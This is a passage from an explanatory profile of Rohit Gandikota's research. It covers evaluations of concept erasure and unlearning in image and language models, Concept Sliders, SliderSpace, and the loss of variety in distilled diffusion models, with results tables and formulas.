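All seven methods seem to have worked with ordinary prompts. The input search restored erased concepts almost to the unedited model's level with UCE, and nearly as much with ESD-x. It recovered less with ESD-u, perhaps because ESD-u edits layers that contribute to a concept even when the prompt doesn't name it. It recovered the least with the three more forceful methods, but recognition of unrelated concepts was 10 to 23 percentage points lower with those methods than with the other four.

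For the altered-generation test, Lu and colleagues ran each prompt several times and kept the image closest to the erased concept. The figures therefore measure what a model can still produce, not how often it would do so.

The replacement images also fitted the two explanations. As gradient ascent and Task Vector became stronger, the model tended to produce one consistent substitute, as expected if the name still steered it towards the same area. ESD produced more varied substitutes, which suggests that the name no longer steered the model towards any particular area.

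Not every method fits neatly into one group. STEREO did well against the input search, but the erased concept reappeared in 21.2% of images in one of the visual-context tests. Another visual-context test is hard to interpret because the images given to the classifier included the part the researchers had supplied. Even gradient ascent scored 61.7% on it.

Lu and colleagues concluded that most existing methods, including ESD and UCE, rely mainly on avoidance. They recommend using several kinds of test, because a method can pass one and fail another.

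### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Lu and colleagues point out that it is often unclear what even a perfect erasure should do. Someone who removes Van Gogh's style may or may not want to remove Edvard Munch's too. Testing only the named concept and a few unrelated ones misses the erasure's effect on related concepts.

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) used 5,056 prompts to test how erasing a concept affects related ones. The prompts covered 79 everyday objects in 11 categories and varied their size, colour and material, as in "small red wooden car". Someone who erases "car" presumably wants the model to stop generating red cars too, but still generate buses.

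ESD, UCE and the four other methods in the study did only part of this. A classifier recognised the requested object in about 92% of the unedited model's images. For erased objects and their variations, this fell to 30.0% with UCE and 32.8% with ESD. For concepts the edit should have preserved, it fell to 66.9% with UCE and 53.9% with ESD, with the largest drops for concepts most similar to the erased one. For example, erasing "blue couch" left the models unable to draw a blue chair.

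Erasing a category by name had little effect on its members. After an edit to remove "vehicle", the classifier still found vehicles in about 94% of images prompted with specific kinds of vehicle, down from 95.7%. With both ESD and UCE, the classifier still found the erased category in more than 80% of images for nine of the eleven categories. Removing an object's variations one after another worked better than removing them all in a single edit, but took many more edits.

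Saha and colleagues also found that an erased object's attributes could move to something else in the picture. If the prompt asks for a blue couch and a potted plant, a model with "couch" erased may draw a blue plant. The classifier detected such mix-ups in 35.0% of images from unedited models, compared with 52.1% with UCE and 60.9% with ESD.

In *RippleBench* (2025), Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, with Gandikota as last author, asked a similar question about language models. They took 584 topics from the WMDP biosecurity questions, found Wikipedia articles ranging from closely related to unrelated for each, and had a language model write 352,961 multiple-choice questions about the articles. For the influenza B virus, the articles include other flu viruses, herd immunity and, among the least related, lists of films.

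At each distance from the erased topic, the researchers averaged the loss of accuracy:

ripple effect at distance x = average of (accuracy before erasure − accuracy after erasure)

They plotted this as a curve for ELM, RMU and six other methods applied to Llama3-8B-Instruct. Every method did the most damage to topics near the target. The damage generally faded with distance, though some remained on distant topics. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as the topics became less related. Two of the other methods, Gradient Difference and Tamper Attack Resistance, caused large losses at every distance. Earlier MMLU evaluations had shown little damage in the same edited models.

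ELM's curve was almost the same in four model families, so the pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the model. During training, ELM's accuracy fell sharply at first and then partly recovered, while RMU's kept falling, so when training stops affects how much nearby knowledge remains.

Rinberg and colleagues also found that the edited models did far better on questions about the closest neighbouring topics than on the original WMDP questions. They took this as a sign that current methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying knowledge. If so, ELM and similar methods have removed less knowledge than a WMDP score near 25% suggests.

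The size of this gap is uncertain, however. It shrinks when the researchers measure distance by how similar the articles are rather than by their rank in a list of search results. Option C is also the correct answer to 44.1% of the new questions, so a model that always chose C would score well above the 25% expected from random guessing. This imbalance doesn't affect the ripple curves, which compare scores on the same questions before and after erasure, but it makes comparisons with WMDP scores less reliable.

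Some of the surviving knowledge may be in parts of the model that erasure methods don't edit. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) argue that most methods don't account for knowledge stored in a language model's token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words as input. When the researchers also edited the embeddings, existing methods erased more and the knowledge was harder to relearn. ELM's adapters in Zephyr-7B start at layer 4, so they leave the embeddings unchanged.

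## What else does he do with the concepts inside a model, and what is he working on now?

Much of Gandikota's other work is about letting users change a concept by degrees instead of erasing it. People who use image generators want to do this more often. For example, someone may want a portrait to look ten years older, but adding "old" to the prompt can change the pose and the background as well as the face.

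### Concept Sliders

In *Concept Sliders* (2023), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues trained a separate low-rank adapter for each attribute, such as age or winter weather. The user sets the attribute's strength with a number. In his 2026 lab talk, Gandikota described the method as ESD's erasing formula with an enhancing formula added.

Training makes a picture more likely if it shows the wanted attribute and less likely if it shows the opposite:

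new probability of a picture ∝ old probability × (probability that it shows the attribute ÷ probability that it shows the opposite)^η

As with ESD, the team turned this into a target for the noise estimate:

target = ε(x,c,t) + η[ε(x,c₊,t) − ε(x,c₋,t)]

For an age slider, c is "person", c₊ is "old person" and c₋ is "young person". The original model makes all three estimates, and training adjusts only the adapter. If the estimates at one point in the picture are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, then with η = 1 the target is 0.3 + (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.7.

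When generating a picture, the user scales the adapter's correction by a number, α. A larger α makes the person older, and a negative α makes them younger. Strengthening ESD's erasure takes another training run, while a slider only needs a different α. The program leaves the slider off for the earliest steps so that the original model sets the layout.

A single pair of prompts can pick up more than the intended attribute. If a model's pictures of old and young people also differ in race, an age slider will change both. To prevent this, the team repeated the subtraction for each race, as in "Asian old person" minus "Asian young person", and added up the results. Race is the same on both sides of each subtraction, so it largely cancels out. This correction lowered an interference score, based on how often race or gender changed, from 0.36 to 0.10. Fine-tuning without the low-rank limit gave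 a score of 0.19 and altered the pictures more overall.

The team compared sliders with two other ways to edit a picture. One, Prompt-to-Prompt, adds a word to the prompt and reuses the original picture's cross-attention to keep the layout. The other, which the team devised for the comparison, adds a second prompt partway through generation. In each cell of the table, the first number is the gain in CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches a description of the attribute (higher is better). The second is LPIPS, which measures how much the picture changed overall (lower is better).

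| Attribute | Prompt-to-Prompt | Second prompt | Slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.10 / 0.15 | 3.14 / 0.13 | 3.93 / 0.06 |
| Hair | 3.45 / 0.15 | 5.14 / 0.15 | 5.59 / 0.10 |
| Sky | 0.43 / 0.15 | 1.55 / 0.14 | 1.56 / 0.13 |
| Rust | 7.67 / 0.25 | 6.67 / 0.18 | 7.60 / 0.09 |

Sliders changed the picture least in all four cases and had the strongest effect in three, though for "sky" their lead over the second prompt was negligible.

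Some attributes, such as the exact shape of an eyebrow, are hard to put into words. For these, Gandikota and colleagues trained sliders on six to eight pairs of before-and-after pictures. Training adds noise to both pictures and minimises

‖ε₋(before) − noise‖² + ‖ε₊(after) − noise‖²

where ε₋ is the model's noise estimate with the slider set to negative and ε₊ the estimate with it set to positive. The adapter therefore has to learn what separates the two pictures. A slider for eye size increased the area of the eyes by 175%, close to the 184% in its training pairs. Two existing methods for teaching a model a new concept managed 97% and 81%, and changed the rest of the picture much more.

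The same procedure can copy controls from an older kind of generator. Individual neurons in StyleGAN, a GAN that draws faces, control features such as cheekbones or the distance between the eyes. The team used StyleGAN to make the picture pairs, then trained sliders on them for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor to the model they had used for ESD.

Sliders could also correct some of SDXL's mistakes. Raters judged the hands distorted in 62% of 150 ordinary SDXL pictures, but in 22% of 150 made with a "fix hands" slider from the same prompts and starting noise. In a separate test of 250 pairs, most raters found the picture made with a general "repair" slider more realistic in about 80% of the pairs. However, FID, the automatic measure of image quality, improved when the slider moved the other way. The hands slider now matters mainly as evidence that SDXL could already draw better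 hands than it usually did, because "every model can do this now", as Gandikota noted in 2026.

The program combines sliders by adding their corrections, each multiplied by its own α. The team combined a "cooked" slider with a "fine dining" slider to vary pictures of food in two ways at once, and found that "fine dining" also made the portions smaller. They showed examples with up to 50 sliders, which together use far more text than fits into one SDXL prompt. In the talk, Gandikota said he had since tested up to 200, and that artists began training and sharing their own sliders soon after the team released the code.

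### SliderSpace

Someone has to think of an attribute before a Concept Slider can be useful for controlling it. At Adobe, Gandikota and his colleagues first tried to build sliders that matched the way people draw, such as sliders for a dog's eyes, ears, snout and tail. According to Adobe Research, they then noticed that the models' pictures varied in a different way, from more like a golden retriever to more like a pit bull. They gave up on the body-part sliders and looked for the variations already in the pictures.

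Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, automated that search. The user supplies one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and the method has three steps:

1. The model generates about 5,000 pictures from the prompt, each from different starting noise.
2. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, and principal component analysis finds the directions in which these lists vary most. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so that no two capture the same variation.
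3. The program trains one slider per direction.

The training objective for slider i is to minimise

1 − cos(Δφᵢ, vᵢ)

where vᵢ is the direction and Δφᵢ is the change in the picture's CLIP numbers when the slider is on. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose CLIP used only two numbers and the direction were (1, 0). A slider that shifted a picture by (3, 4) would have a cosine of 0.6 and a loss of 0.4, while a shift of (5, 0) would have no loss.

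Finding 64 directions takes about an hour on one professional graphics processor, an eighth of the time needed to train 64 Concept Sliders. The directions come without names, so the team used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label them from example pictures. Its labels for the "monster" directions included "spiky" and "metallic armor". In his talk, Gandikota said most of the labels he was showing didn't match the pictures.

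To measure variety, the team used DreamSim, which estimates how different two pictures look to people. They made 2,500 pictures per concept, switching on three of 32 sliders at random for each picture. The pictures varied more than the ordinary output of SDXL-DMD, a distilled version of SDXL, and matched their prompts about as well. People then compared grids of pictures made with and without SliderSpace. The table shows how often they preferred the SliderSpace grid.

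| Compared with | More diverse | More useful | More creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-DMD | 72.4% | 66.0% | 68.1% |
| SDXL-DMD with prompts from a language model | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Full SDXL | 65.3% | 61.2% | 59.2% |

In a harder test, the team tried to use SliderSpace to recover the range of artistic styles in a model. Volunteers in a project called ParrotZone had already found, by hand, 4,388 artists whom SDXL can imitate. The team ran SliderSpace on the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist", found 64 directions, and used FID to measure the distance between the resulting pictures and pictures made using the artists' names. SliderSpace scored 19.12, compared with 32.86 for 64 hand-chosen Concept Sliders, 38.84 for style names suggested by language models, and 76.08 for a generic prompt.

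People rated the SliderSpace pictures about as diverse as those made with real artists' names (preferring them 54% of the time) and somewhat more useful (63%). But the 64 directions don't correspond to individual artists, so someone looking for a particular painter's style may not find a slider for it.

SliderSpace's results also depend on CLIP, because the method can only find variation that CLIP registers. The paper warns that CLIP or any substitute may carry biases from its training data and miss culturally specific concepts. When the team replaced CLIP with FaceNet, a face-recognition model, the sliders for "person" controlled features such as age, and some of them also worked on dogs.

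### Why faster models repeat themselves

Distilled models are fast, but their pictures for any one prompt tend to look alike. SDXL takes 50 steps and 9.22 seconds per picture, while the distilled version takes 4 steps and 0.64 seconds. Given the prompt "cartoon character" repeatedly, the distilled model draws much the same creature in the same pose and style. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) looked for the cause of this similarity.

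They first checked whether distillation had destroyed some of the model's concepts, in which case sliders trained on SDXL should fail on distilled models. The sliders they tried all worked on four distilled versions without retraining. A "smile" slider raised the CLIP score by 19.7% on SDXL and by 14.0% to 33.5% on the distilled models. SliderSpace directions for "car" also transferred. The paper's claim that the controls transfer "perfectly" is too strong, since the size of the effect varied, but the distilled models could clearly still produce the variations.

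Gandikota and Bau then looked at when each model fixes the layout of a picture. At any step, the model's noise estimate implies a finished picture:

implied picture = (noisy picture − √(1 − ᾱ) × noise estimate) ÷ √ᾱ

Here ᾱ runs from nearly 0 at the start of generation to 1 at the end. The implied pictures can show details that never reach the final image. For a prompt that asked for a dog and a cat, SDXL's final image showed only a dog, but a cat's face was visible in the implied picture at step 10. Across 10,000 prompts, the distilled models' implied pictures were close to the final images after a single step, while SDXL needed about 30% of its steps to get that close.

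The paper's supplementary material gives a theoretical reason for the loss of variety. A model that learns by minimising squared error tends towards the average of the possible answers. If half of them are 0 and half are 1, the best single guess is 0.5, and the variety is gone. The formula for the implied picture divides by √ᾱ, which is smallest at the start, so the first step magnifies the loss of variety most. This explanation fits some distilled models better than others, since the method behind SDXL-DMD2, the version used in the main comparison, dropped the kind of training loss the explanation depends on.

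The experiments are stronger evidence. Gandikota and Bau used SDXL for the first of the four steps and the distilled model for the other three. To measure variety, they made 100 pictures for each of five prompts and averaged the DreamSim distances between the pictures; a higher average means more variety. A lower FID is better.

| Method | Steps | Time per picture | Variety | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
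| SDXL | 50 | 9.22 s | 0.337 | 12.74 |
| Distilled model | 4 | 0.64 s | 0.264 | 15.52 |
| SDXL for the first step only | 4 | 0.64 s | 0.350 | 10.79 |

The combined method produced more varied images than the distilled model for all five prompts, and more varied images than SDXL for three of them. Using the distilled model for the first step and SDXL for the rest did not improve variety, which supports the claim that the first step is responsible for the difference.

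The remedy requires enough memory to hold both models. Skipping the distilled model's first step avoids this and increases variety, but worsens other measures of picture quality. Gandikota and Bau suggested that future distillation methods could address the loss of variety during training. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* describes such a method, which trains the first step with a separate objective to preserve variety and the later steps to improve quality.

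### Other recent work

*Opt-In Art* (2025), led by Hui Ren and Materzyńska with Gandikota as a co-author, takes the opposite approach to ESD in addressing artists' objections. The team trained an image generator on data with no art in it, then added a style from a few examples. According to Gandikota's homepage, the model can imitate art after seeing fewer than five pictures. Artists could in principle choose whether to contribute, but the result suggests that leaving an artist's work out of the training data does little to stop someone with a handful of examples from imitating it.

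In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (May 2026), Ge, Gandikota and colleagues studied FLUX.2, a model that can edit a reference picture according to a written instruction. FLUX.2 doesn't have the kind of separate cross-attention layers that UCE edits. The prompt, the reference picture and the new picture all pass through the same attention layers, so the researchers asked how information gets from the reference picture to the new one.

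The researchers took the model's internal representation of the prompt partway through an edit and used it to generate a new picture, with no reference picture and an empty prompt. Anything from the reference that reappeared must have been stored with the prompt's words. The reference's colour reappeared in 100% of cases and its style in 91.8%, but a person's identity never did. Consistent with this, colour and style mostly disappeared when the researchers blocked the model's internal connection from the reference picture to the words, while faces depended on the direct connection between the two pictures.

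Gandikota also co-wrote two 2026 papers outside image generation. ML Anthology lists *In-Context Algebra*, which he wrote with Eric Todd, Jannik Brinkmann and Bau. Northeastern University's profile of him lists *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper with 38 authors, including Bau.

### What he says he is trying to do

Gandikota told Adobe Research in 2025 that he wanted to build "an atlas of what a diffusion model knows", and that he always asks how such knowledge could "enhance human capabilities". His homepage says that people are "only scratching the surface" of how they interact with generative models.

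He gave a fuller argument in his April 2026 talk to the lab. Bau introduced him by saying that computer vision sometimes seems close to solved, and Gandikota replied that it had only just started. In his view, widely adopted tools are those that "extend human intention", and image generators still do this badly. A user can read a language model's answer and change any word, but can't read the many choices behind a picture or change just one of them. He therefore argued that interpretability, the study of how models work inside, matters more for images than for text.

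He overstated part of this when he said that someone who wants to swap a bass for a guitar in a generated picture is almost back to starting from scratch. Models such as FLUX.2 already make edits like that from a written instruction. His point about the hidden choices still holds. He said he hoped models plan a layout first and then fill in each object, but that he didn't know whether they do.

Gandikota's own statements about erasure have been less consistent than his papers. In December 2025 he posted that none of the unlearning methods his team had tested really erased knowledge and that "they simply hide it". The paper he was announcing, by Lu and colleagues, was more careful and distinguished between avoiding knowledge and destroying it. In the April talk, he again described ESD as a way to find a concept in a model and remove it "precisely".

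Northeastern University lists AI safety among his research interests, but his profile there, his homepage, his December 2025 posts and his comments to Adobe contain no views on how dangerous advanced AI might be or how governments should regulate it. The ELM paper's warning about a false sense of security comes jointly from its four authors and concerns only the limits of unlearning.
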